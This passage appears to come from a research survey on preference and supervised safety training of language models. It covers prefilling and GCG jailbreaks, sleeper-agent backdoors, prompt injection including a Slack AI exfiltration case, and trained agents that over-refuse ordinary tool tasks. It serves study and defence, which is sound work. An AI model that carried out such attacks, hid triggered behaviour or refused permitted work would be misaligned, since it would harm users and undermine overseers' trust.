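Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, ran DPO on English preference pairs only and found that toxicity also fell in other languages. This is good evidence that a preference learned in English can affect what a model writes in another language. But avoiding toxic text is a different task from refusing a politely worded request for help with a burglary, so the result may not hold for refusals.

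*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* also covers refusals, but it doesn't test an unseen language, because its safety data included all six languages in the evaluation. The researchers created the training prompts by having a model rephrase 100 of the human-written prompts in each language, then tested on the rest of that collection, so this is in effect a held-out test in six languages.

SFT followed by DPO reduced the rate of harmful answers in all six languages. Relative to the rate before training, it fell by 79% in Arabic, 72% in Hindi and 32% in French. In French, harmful answers to local prompts increased despite the overall drop. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that languages with less text in the original model's training data had more to gain.

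People also rated a smaller sample of answers and found harm in 56.7% of the original model's. DPO without the extra SFT stage reduced this to 38.3%, SFT followed by DPO to 30.5%, and SFT alone to 25.6%. Adding DPO after SFT therefore didn't improve safety in this experiment, but it did make general answers somewhat more helpful. A judge preferred them to the original model's 71% of the time, compared with 67% for SFT alone.

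More recently, Zbib and colleagues in Arabic, Menezes and colleagues in Portuguese, and Lemofouet and colleagues in Hausa trained models with safety data in the language they tested. Their studies show that developers can train safety in a particular language, but don't show that safety data in other languages would be enough. In the Hausa study, the original model already refused every harmful prompt, probably because its Hausa was so poor. A low harmful response rate in a new language is therefore good evidence of transfer only if the model can write useful answers to harmless requests in that language.

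### Shared data and disagreeing judges

These studies are not fully independent, because they share datasets or use ones built by many of the same researchers. Three of the four from 2026 used PKU-SafeRLHF as their only safety training data, and it supplied about 64% of the pairs in Kumar and colleagues' filtered dataset. Many of the same researchers built PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, which Janiak and colleagues used as an outside benchmark. One study included Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data in its training set, and another used it as a test set. All four studies used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the results would hold for the much larger models that companies deploy.

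Whether training appears to have worked can depend on which classifier judges the answers. Liu, Yang and colleagues had two safety classifiers label the same answers from the original Llama-3-8B and from the model after plain DPO. On HarmBench, one of their outside benchmarks, the share of answers that MD-Judge rated harmful fell from 87.5% to 41.0% after DPO, while the share that Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard rated harmful rose slightly, from 23.5% to 28.5%.

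Human raters don't always agree with the judges either. In the multilingual sample, GPT-4 rated 30.8% of the original model's answers as harmful, while human raters rated 56.7% as harmful. After SFT followed by DPO, the figures were 14.4% and 30.5%. GPT-4 missed about half of the harm each time, but both sets of ratings show harm falling by about half. A comparison between two models can therefore be roughly right even when both absolute rates are much too low.

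Kumar and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, more closely. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 answers, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers it labeled safe. But GPT-4o-mini had also selected the training pairs, so any kind of harm it tends to miss could have entered the training data as a preferred answer and then gone undetected in the test.

A low harmful response rate on a new benchmark may also come from refusing too much. Kumar and colleagues found over-refusal rates of 1.6% or less on XSTest. Liu, Yang and colleagues used a harder set of harmless prompts and found high over-refusal after every preference method they tested. Llama-3.2-3B over-refused more after CompassDPO than after plain DPO, so part of CompassDPO's safety gain on that model may come from general caution. Zhao and colleagues used only the harmful prompts from XSTest, so their results don't show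 whether Balanced DPO also causes over-refusal.

### Behaviour that depends on a cue

Some failures would escape all of these tests. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared in the prompt, such as a statement that the year was 2024. Standard safety training, including SFT and reinforcement learning, did not remove the hidden behaviour.

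The researchers built this behaviour into the model on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces it. The result matters most to a developer who starts from a model with unknown training data. If the safety prompts never contain the cue, the model already answers them well, and neither SFT nor DPO has a bad answer to correct. More benchmarks won't reveal the problem unless one includes the cue.

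## Why does the trained refusal often depend on the first few words?

Rewording a refused request has often been enough to get it answered, partly because safety training tends to change how a reply begins more than how it continues. Researchers call this shallow safety alignment. When asked to help plan a burglary, a trained model may begin with "I cannot" and then finish the refusal much as the pretrained model would have after the same words. If a new wording gets the model to begin with "Sure" instead, it may go on to give the burglary plan, as it would have before safety training.

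### Comparing the models token by token

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with the pretrained models behind them. They took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer $h$ to each. At every position $t$, they gave both models the prompt and the harmful text so far, then measured how far apart their predictions for the next token were:

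$$D_t = \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<t})\big]$$

$D_t$ is zero wherever safety training left the predictions unchanged. $D_t$ was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models predicted its next words much as the pretrained models did.

Changing only the opening of an answer can be enough to make a model look safe. When Qi and colleagues forced every answer from two pretrained models to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers to the instructions fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, without any safety training. Pretraining text contains many apologies followed by refusals, so these models could already complete a refusal after an apology. Safety training can therefore succeed on an ordinary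 test by making such an opening likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

A harmful opening makes the model less likely to refuse. In a prefilling attack, someone writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers on its own, but it gave them 42.1% of the time after five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% of the time after 40. Anyone who runs an open model can prefill its answers, and some companies have offered prefilling as a feature.

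Other attacks influence the opening indirectly. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes an opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely, and unusual sampling settings give the model more chances to start with something other than a refusal. A reworded request could work the same way, although Qi and colleagues did not test rewording.

Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT went through SFT and RLHF, so these results don't directly concern DPO. Qi and colleagues argue that SFT data rarely includes an answer that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, because people don't write that way. If a model always opens with a refusal during RLHF, training never penalises what it would write after a harmful opening.

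DPO trains on the whole harmful answer, but its loss depends only on the answer's total log-probability. Suppose DPO lowers the log-probability of a 100-token burglary plan by 18. The loss is the same whether the first token accounts for the entire drop or each token accounts for 0.18. If the first token accounts for the entire drop, anyone who supplies that token gets the rest of the plan with its original probability.

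Measurements suggest that DPO acts mainly, but not only, on the opening of an answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, also compared models token by token and found DPO's effect mostly in the first tokens. Kumar and colleagues measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. At positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 3.3 on their scale with plain DPO and 9.0 when they ordered the training pairs from easy to hard. This ordering also made the models more resistant to prefilling. How far into an answer DPO's effect reaches therefore depends on how developers run it as well as on the loss.

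### Why later words get a weaker push

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute this concentration in the first few words to autoregressive consistency, their name for a model's tendency to continue an answer in the direction it has already taken. Once a refusal has begun, its remaining words are already likely, so training does little to change their probabilities.

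In the earlier SFT example, the model initially gave "I'm", "sorry" and "but" probabilities of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.90. A model computes a score called a logit for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. SFT raises the correct token's logit using a gradient of size $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's current probability. The gradient's size is 0.98 for "I'm", 0.70 for "sorry" and 0.10 for "but".

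DPO multiplies all of these forces by the same factor for the whole pair, so the imbalance remains. It also pushes down each token of the harmful answer in proportion to $1-p$, so a harmful word that is nearly certain given the words before it gets only a weak push.

Lyu and colleagues turn this into a proof. They assume that, after some position $t_c$, the pretrained model gives each next token of both answers a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Write $p$ for the list of all next-token probabilities. The matrix $A = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ describes how these probabilities respond to changes in the logits. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of its squared entries satisfies

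$$\|A\|_F^2 = \text{tr}(A^2) \le \text{tr}(A) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \le 1-(1-\epsilon)^2 < 2\epsilon$$

If $C$ is an upper limit on how fast the logits change with the model's parameters, the chain rule gives a limit on the SFT gradient from each late token:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big\| < \frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}, \qquad t > t_c$$

The DPO gradient for a pair is the difference between the two answers' summed token gradients, multiplied by a factor smaller than beta. Because the gradients from late tokens are small, their contribution to the DPO gradient is small too. The proof then goes one training step at a time. A small step hardly changes the late tokens' probabilities, so they stay high and their gradients stay small at the next step. For a fixed number of steps and a low enough learning rate, the trained model's predictions for late tokens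 stay close to the pretrained model's.

The assumption is much stronger than the measurements support. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5, the limit on the gradient is $2C$, which is not small. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence supports only a weaker version of the assumption, but they point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would fit.

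But a token with a probability of 0.5 still gets about half of the maximum push, and a long refusal has many such tokens. So the argument explains why the first words individually get the strongest push, but it doesn't fully explain why so much of the total change falls on them.

By the same reasoning, a model should also be able to turn harmful in the middle of an answer. Lyu and colleagues cut off a refusal at a random point, added a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. By their measure, the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it. However, they counted any continuation without a refusal phrase in its next 50 tokens as a success, even if the text was confused or harmless. The true rate of harmful answers was probably lower, but a refusal at the start clearly did not determine how the answer would end.

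### What training leaves inside the network

If safety training mostly changes which kind of answer begins, the ability to produce the other kind should still be in the network. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found this for toxic text in GPT2-medium, a small older model. Each layer of such a network has a block of neurons whose combined output is

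$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector that represents the text at that point. Each neuron has a key $k_i$, which determines when it becomes active, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the output. The function $f$ sets how active the neuron is. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity from the model's internal vectors, then searched for neurons whose values pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights. Many of these values made swear words or insults more likely.

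They then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. On prompts chosen to provoke toxicity, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Fluency declined only slightly, with perplexity on Wikipedia text rising from 21.7 to 23.3.

The toxic neurons were almost unchanged, and every parameter the researchers compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. Small changes throughout the layers had shifted $x$ away from the toxic neurons' keys, so those neurons became less active. When Lee and colleagues reactivated them, the toxic text returned. In this model, DPO had bypassed the capacity for toxicity without removing it. The experiment did not involve refusals, so it supports the account of shallow refusals only by analogy.

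A model may continue a harmful answer even when its network contains a usable signal that the text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the marker that normally opens the model's turn, inserts it partway through an answer, and examines the network's internal state at that marker. The later the marker appears, the more easily a linear classifier can use that state to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. The internal states at the answer's own words give a much weaker signal.

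In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of refusals in pretrained models by searching for a refusal circuit, a small set of neurons that can produce refusals without the other neurons in the same blocks. They froze the model's weights and optimized the choice of neurons so that the chosen ones would produce refusals and the rest would produce harmful answers. In Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, a circuit of less than 1% of the neurons refused every harmful prompt in a new dataset. The complete pretrained models refused between 16% and 48% of these prompts.

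Switching off the circuit raised the harmful response rate on HarmBench from 33–48% to 88–91%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the circuit matters for refusal. The perfect refusal rate is weaker evidence, because a circuit that refused everything would also score 100% on harmful prompts.

Yu and colleagues then followed the circuit in Llama-3-8B during SFT. The overlap between circuits from neighbouring checkpoints fell gradually from 98% to 78%, and after several checkpoints the circuit shared about 60% of its neurons with the original. They interpret this as SFT gradually changing a mechanism that already existed. But two independent searches on the same checkpoint found circuits that shared only 26% of their neurons, so a model has many possible refusal circuits, and they followed just one. They did not trace the circuit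 during DPO.

They used both methods to test whether training only the circuit would be enough. Each cell in the table gives results for ordinary LoRA training, training a random set of neurons the same size as the circuit, and training only the circuit.

| Model and method | Harmful response rate, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 17.0 / 18.9 / 5.7% | 18.8 / 2.8 / 1.6% |
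| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 17.0 / 6.9 / 0.6% | 2.8 / 3.6 / 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SFT | 0.6 / 20.8 / 6.9% | 28.4 / 5.6 / 6.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, DPO | 0 / 0 / 0% | 34.8 / 8.0 / 17.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SFT | 0.6 / 9.4 / 2.5% | 7.6 / 5.2 / 5.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 16.4 / 37.7 / 7.6% | 4.8 / 2.0 / 5.6% |

Under SFT, training the circuit led to fewer harmful answers than training random neurons in all three models, with similar over-refusal. Under DPO, the results were less consistent. For Qwen, training random neurons worked just as well on HarmBench and led to less over-refusal. These results don't allow a fair comparison of SFT with DPO because the two methods used different datasets.

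Training only the circuit also preserved more general ability under SFT. Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 50.3% to 45.8% with ordinary SFT but only to 48.9% with circuit training. But circuit training improved safety only slightly. On the harmful prompts in XSTest, Llama gave harmful answers 64.5% of the time before training, 50.5% after ordinary SFT and 62.0% after circuit training. The low over-refusal may therefore be partly because the model learned to refuse less overall.

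### Training on answers that recover

Besides training a model to reason in writing before it answers, developers can train it on refusals that start partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues built "safety recovery examples," which consist of a prompt, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. For the burglary prompt, the text after the prompt might read "Step 1: Find a window that I cannot fulfill your request." People wouldn't write such text and a model would almost never sample it, so it is missing from ordinary SFT and preference data.

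They added these examples to further SFT on Llama-2-7B-Chat, along with ordinary instructions $x'$ and the model's original answers $y'$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. This works partly because autoregressive consistency makes the first word of a refusal very unlikely after a harmful opening, so training strongly raises that word's probability even when it comes 100 tokens into the answer.

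With only 256 harmful prompts, the extra training greatly reduced the harmful response rate under attack.

| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench prompts | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI prompts | 54.9% | 11.3% |

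The model's ordinary ability fell only slightly. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%, though this test doesn't measure over-refusal.

Recovery examples of this kind always put the harmful text at the start. Lyu and colleagues instead inserted it at 32 random points in a refusal, picked the point where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text rather than restart the refusal, and trained the model to refuse from there. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of further SFT. Each cell shows the rate for 25 tokens of harmful text, then for 100.

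| Training | Harmful text inserted in a refusal | Harmful text at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6 / 85.8% | 75.3 / 84.3% |
| Recovery from the start | 18.4 / 34.3% | 3.8 / 20.9% |
| Recovery from the worst point | 2.7 / 5.9% | 6.5 / 21.2% |

Training on more ordinary refusals gave hardly any protection, which supports the claim that the models lacked practice at recovering. Both recovery methods used 50 tokens of harmful text in training and worked less well against 100 tokens. These rates again come from matching refusal phrases, which favours models trained to produce those phrases. Under HarmBench's own evaluation, training the model to recover from the worst point still reduced GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5%.

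The method wasn't better everywhere. On Gemma-2-9B-it, attacks with 25 harmful tokens at the start succeeded 13.8% of the time after training on the worst points, compared with 7.1% after the simpler recovery training. Lyu and colleagues mixed in ordinary instructions to protect the model's general ability, but they report no scores for it, so we don't know whether the training reduced it.

### Adding a push against harmful answers

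Zhao, Cai and colleagues combine recovery training with a second term that lowers the probability of harmful answers. Their method is called Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

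The first term is the SFT loss on a refusal that follows part of a harmful answer. The second, negative preference optimization, is the DPO loss without the preferred answer, up to a constant factor. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to produce enough harmful answers for both terms.

DOOR separates the two goals, which keeps the push towards refusal from fading. In the earlier worked example, DPO's weight on the burglary pair dropped from 0.5 to 0.17 by the time the margin reached 16, even though the refusal had become less likely through likelihood displacement. In DOOR, the weight on the refusal's log-probability stays at 1 however unlikely the harmful answer becomes.

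A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight than plain SFT to the tokens that turn an answer towards refusal, such as "Sorry" or "However". To calculate each token's weight, it divides the token's probability under a safer model, such as one trained with DPO, by its probability under the reference model, then raises the result to the power $1/\tau$. A higher temperature $\tau$ makes the weights more similar.

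In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, Zhao, Cai and colleagues report large reductions in harmful answers under prefilling attacks and suffix attacks such as GCG. They also report better resistance to attacks that lead up to a harmful request over several turns.

The second term lowers the probability of harmful answers. This doesn't prove that the harmful knowledge is gone, although the researchers describe the term as unlearning it. The term works much like the part of DPO that lowers the probability of rejected answers, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment DPO left the toxic neurons in place.

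Training a model to make harmful text less likely can also damage its general ability. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that the crudest method, reversing the SFT gradient on harmful answers, significantly harmed the model. Negative preference optimization is gentler because its gradient shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely relative to the reference model. DOOR also includes ordinary SFT on harmless Alpaca instructions, which the researchers say minimizes the loss of general ability. Few of those instructions resemble harmful requests, so this training probably does little to prevent over-refusal.

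## Does it hold when the model uses tools?

Safety training on chat data carries over only partly to agents, which are language models that complete tasks in many steps by calling tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. How much carries over depends on the model. Training on examples of tool use can make agents much safer, but in several experiments it also made them much worse at ordinary tasks. DPO has worked most clearly against prompt injection, where the rule itself determines which answer is better.

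### When the first output is a tool call

A model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. Because the call is text, SFT and DPO can change its probability as they would for any other text. But refusals in chat data are sentences, and much of their effect depends on the first few words. If the model's output opens with a tool call, the software may run the tool before the model writes any of those words.

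A chat model does harm through what it tells the user, while an agent can also send a message or move money, which an apology does not reverse. Each step may look harmless on its own, and the fact that makes a step forbidden, such as who owns a file, may emerge only after the agent has started work.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) measured whether a model fetches a web page for a harmful request separately from how it then answers. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, one tool that fetches a web page. They made 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a real page on the subject. When asked only to summarise the page, the models fetched it at least 95% of the time. For the harmful requests, the rate ranged from 7.8% for Mistral-7B to 89.9% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Once a model had fetched the page, its answer was harmful 74.5% of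 the time on average.

In 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. The call itself did little damage because this tool only reads a page, but a call to a payment tool would already have sent the money despite the refusal.

The models responded to the requested action as well as the subject. In 147 of the requests, replacing the harmful action (such as "explain how to produce") with a neutral one raised the rate of tool calls by an average of 19 percentage points, while replacing the harmful topic raised it by 8. Some rewordings also made the request less natural, so the change in meaning may not account for all of the 19 points.

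### Training on written refusals

Nawal and colleagues tested transfer directly by fine-tuning each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. The training data contained no tool calls. The table shows the share of requests on which each model fetched the page.

| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Harmless requests, after |
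|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |

In the first three models, learning to refuse in text clearly reduced harmful tool calls and preserved nearly all the harmless ones. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool, and Qwen repeated tool-call tokens. The training data contained no tool calls, so these models may have lost the ability to use the tool properly, in which case their results are little evidence about refusal. Nawal and colleagues used one recipe and one random seed per model and did not try DPO, so they treat the result as a pilot.

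They also looked inside the models for a link between written refusal and tool use. In each model, they found the direction in its internal activations that separates written refusals from compliant answers, then shifted the activations toward refusal when the model was about to decide on a call. Compared with a shift in a random direction, this cut calls by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33 in Hermes and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning had also reduced harmful calls most in Mistral-Nemo, then Hermes, then Llama-3.1-8B. But in Qwen, the shift toward refusal increased calls by 12 points. Written refusal and tool use thus seem to share some internal mechanisms in certain models, but a matching order across three models is weak evidence that these shared mechanisms explain the transfer.

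A model's response to a harmful request also depends on what came earlier in the session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) tested seven models on 400 harmful requests in simulated settings such as a bank account or an email inbox, after 0 to 20 ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely on 5.7% of the requests when they came first and on 57.8% after 20 tasks. Gemma 4 26B, the safest of the seven, improved from 82.9% to 91.8%. Most agent benchmarks present the harmful request first, which is when models are least safe.

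Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks activate a more careful "agent persona". Safety still improved when they replaced the model's own replies to those tasks with filler text, so the requests seem to matter more than the replies. But some filler also made the models worse at calling tools, and an agent that calls fewer tools does less harm. The version with the model's own replies is better evidence because safety rose while scores on ordinary tool tasks stayed about the same.

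### Safety SFT on agent data

If chat data transfers unreliably, a developer can train directly on tool use. AgentAlign is a dataset of 18,749 examples that combines refusals of harmful agent requests with harmless tasks carried out with tools. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-4B in one pass through the dataset.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safe on their own harmful requests, first in the session | 44.1% | 91.4% |
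| Safe on AgentHarm | 60.8% | 100% |
| Safe on Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 64.5% |
| Correct on BFCL Multi-Turn, ordinary tool tasks | 64.0% | 17.0% |
| Correct on API-Bank, ordinary tool tasks | 85.6% | 64.8% |

The model became much safer but lost nearly three quarters of its score on BFCL's multi-turn tool tasks. According to Sun and colleagues, AgentAlign had reported minimal loss of usefulness. It measured usefulness on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, while BFCL requires a series of correct calls and checks the final state of a simulated system. Both results can be right, because a model may remain willing to help and still get one of the calls wrong.

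Sun and colleagues conclude that the model became overcautious and largely stopped calling tools, but the benchmark scores alone can't distinguish caution from lost skill. Lost skill is possible because AgentAlign is older than this version of Qwen3-4B, so none of its tool calls came from the model being trained, and training on other models' answers has damaged general ability in chat too. The result shows that including harmless tool tasks in the training mix does not guarantee that the model stays good at them. It comes from one model and one dataset, so it doesn't show that safety SFT has to do this much damage.

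### Prompt injection as a preference

In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from text that the agent reads while doing a legitimate job. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case involving Slack AI, an assistant that searches a company's messages. An attacker posts an instruction in a public channel. When a colleague later asks the assistant to find confidential information, the search also returns the attacker's post. The assistant follows the instruction and produces a link with the secret encoded in it, which sends the secret to the attacker when the colleague clicks it.

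The rule against this is to follow the user's instruction and treat everything in the data as data. Applying the rule produces preference pairs without human labelling. Suppose the user asks for a Python function, and the data reads "Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist?" The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is about dinosaurs. SecAlign runs DPO on such pairs, with special markers in the prompt to separate the instruction from the data.

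These pairs avoid several problems of refusal pairs. Nobody has to decide how harmful an answer is. The two answers have little in common, which should reduce the risk of likelihood displacement. The preferred answer is also useful, so a model can't satisfy the rule by refusing everything.

*StruQ* (2024), an earlier defence from an overlapping team, uses the same separation of instruction and data but trains with SFT, on the preferred answer alone. Chen and colleagues argue that leaving out the rejected answer matters because a language model can give countless answers, so making the preferred one more likely doesn't necessarily make the one the attacker wants less likely. They argue that it would hardly matter for a classifier with a few labels, where making the right label more likely makes the wrong ones less likely.

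SecAlign's training used only two simple attacks. One puts the attacker's instruction straight into the data. The other first adds a fake answer to the user's request, so that the original task looks finished. The tests included attacks absent from training, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, and three methods that search automatically for text that makes the attack succeed. The automated attacks are a demanding test because the attacker could inspect the model's weights.

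Across five models, none of the handwritten attacks succeeded. Automated attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, while their success rates against StruQ were more than four times as high. One automated attack beat StruQ more than half the time. StruQ's own evaluation reported that it was secure against many handwritten attacks but only improved resistance to automated ones. So the rejected answer seems to help most against unfamiliar attacks, much as it did with disguised requests in Irpan and colleagues' experiments.

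Chen and colleagues also report that SecAlign left models about as useful in general as before. They later used an improved version to build Meta SecAlign, an open 70-billion-parameter model that they describe as more robust than existing industry products, especially in agents.

### When the defence breaks ordinary tasks

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested these defences on 97 agent tasks involving office work, banking, travel and Slack. The tasks contained no real attacks, but the researchers added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results. They also gave the models harmless technical documents containing phrases such as "bypass certificate validation" and counted refusals.

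| Model | Valid first action | Tasks completed | Harmless documents refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 86.6% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B with StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.9% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B with StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B with SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% | 0.2% |

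The first column is the most informative because it covers the point when the agent has read only its instructions and the task, so there is nothing to defend against. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, Llama-3-8B listed the files, while the SecAlign version replied that it could not interact with file systems. All of SecAlign's failures at this step were refusals, while most of StruQ's were badly formed tool calls.

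Li and Zhao attribute the damage to shortcut learning, in which a model learns surface patterns of attacks instead of what makes them attacks. This explains the refused documents well, but it explains the first-step failures less well because those prompts contain no attack-like text. Training on single answers may instead have weakened the models' use of tools. Li and Zhao also say that early failures repeat until the agent runs out of steps. That happened in nearly every task for Mistral with SecAlign, but Llama with StruQ usually recovered, completing 80% of its tasks despite failing at the first step 77% of the time.

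Li and Zhao's claim that the defences also made the models less secure is weaker. Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of 289 adversarial prompts before SecAlign training and 26.7% after, which they count as a drop in attack detection. But SecAlign trains a model to ignore the injected instruction and carry on with the user's task, so a model that did this perfectly would refuse nothing and score zero. Some of the prompts were also disguised harmful requests from the user, such as a novelist asking for realistic dialogue about exploits, and SecAlign is designed on the assumption that the user's own instruction is harmless.

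In Li and Zhao's comparison, Meta SecAlign's completion rate was almost as high as Llama-3-8B's, so DPO against injections doesn't have to ruin an agent. The true loss may be larger, because Meta SecAlign was trained from the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which might have scored higher than Llama-3-8B. Li and Zhao also report a refusal rate of 0.2% for Meta SecAlign, which is impossible on a set of 61 documents, the size they give, so it probably comes from a different test.

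### Preferences between whole trajectories

SecAlign compares pairs of single answers, whereas an agent's trajectory is the full record of a task, including its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Two trajectories can end with identical refusals even though one agent refused at once and the other refused only after following an injected instruction to a login page and giving away a password by entering it there.

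DPO could in principle train on such a pair. Write $a_t$ for what the model writes at step $t$ and $h_t$ for everything before it, including tool results. The margin between a preferred trajectory $w$ and a rejected one $l$ becomes

$$m_\theta = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid h^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t \mid h^w_t)} - \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid h^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t \mid h^l_t)}$$

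The loss excludes tool results because the model doesn't write them. As with single answers, the loss depends only on each trajectory's total log-probability ratio, so it does not identify the step where the rejected trajectory went wrong.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, used preferences between trajectories with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Their method, MOSAIC, has the agent plan, optionally write out a safety check, and then act or refuse. Refusing is a tool call of its own, which ends the task. For each training task, the model makes four attempts $\tau_1$ to $\tau_4$, and a judge model compares every pair of them. An attempt's main reward is its number of wins, with a tie counting as half:

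$$R(\tau_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(\tau_i, \tau_j), \qquad P \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}$$

They tested three models on benchmarks that they had not used in training. Each cell gives the rate before and after training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Injections through tool results that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 / 87% | 13 / 15% | 40 / 33% | 90 / 84% |
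| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86 / 89% | 13 / 23% | 46 / 43% | 44 / 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94 / 88% | 43 / 19% | 28 / 39% | 78 / 91% |

Agarwal and colleagues call these gains "model-adaptive" because training corrected each model's main weakness. That description fits Phi-4 less well, since it became more useful but also easier to attack. Still, the loss of skill that followed safety SFT on AgentAlign did not recur. On BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks, Qwen2.5 improved from 21.0% to 28.5%.

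Comparing trajectories in pairs seems to help. When the judge scored each trajectory separately instead, Qwen2.5 refused 79% of harmful tasks rather than 87%, and injections through tool results succeeded 44% of the time rather than 33%. Without the written safety check, refusals fell to 59%. But the check can't explain every gain, because Qwen3 wrote one on only 0.1% of its turns in one benchmark.

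None of this shows how DPO on the same trajectories would compare. In Yin and colleagues' experiment with missing tools, DPO on tool-use pairs erased about half the skill the model had gained from reinforcement learning. MOSAIC samples new attempts from the current model throughout training, which might protect the model's skills better than a fixed set of pairs.

### Measuring safety and usefulness together

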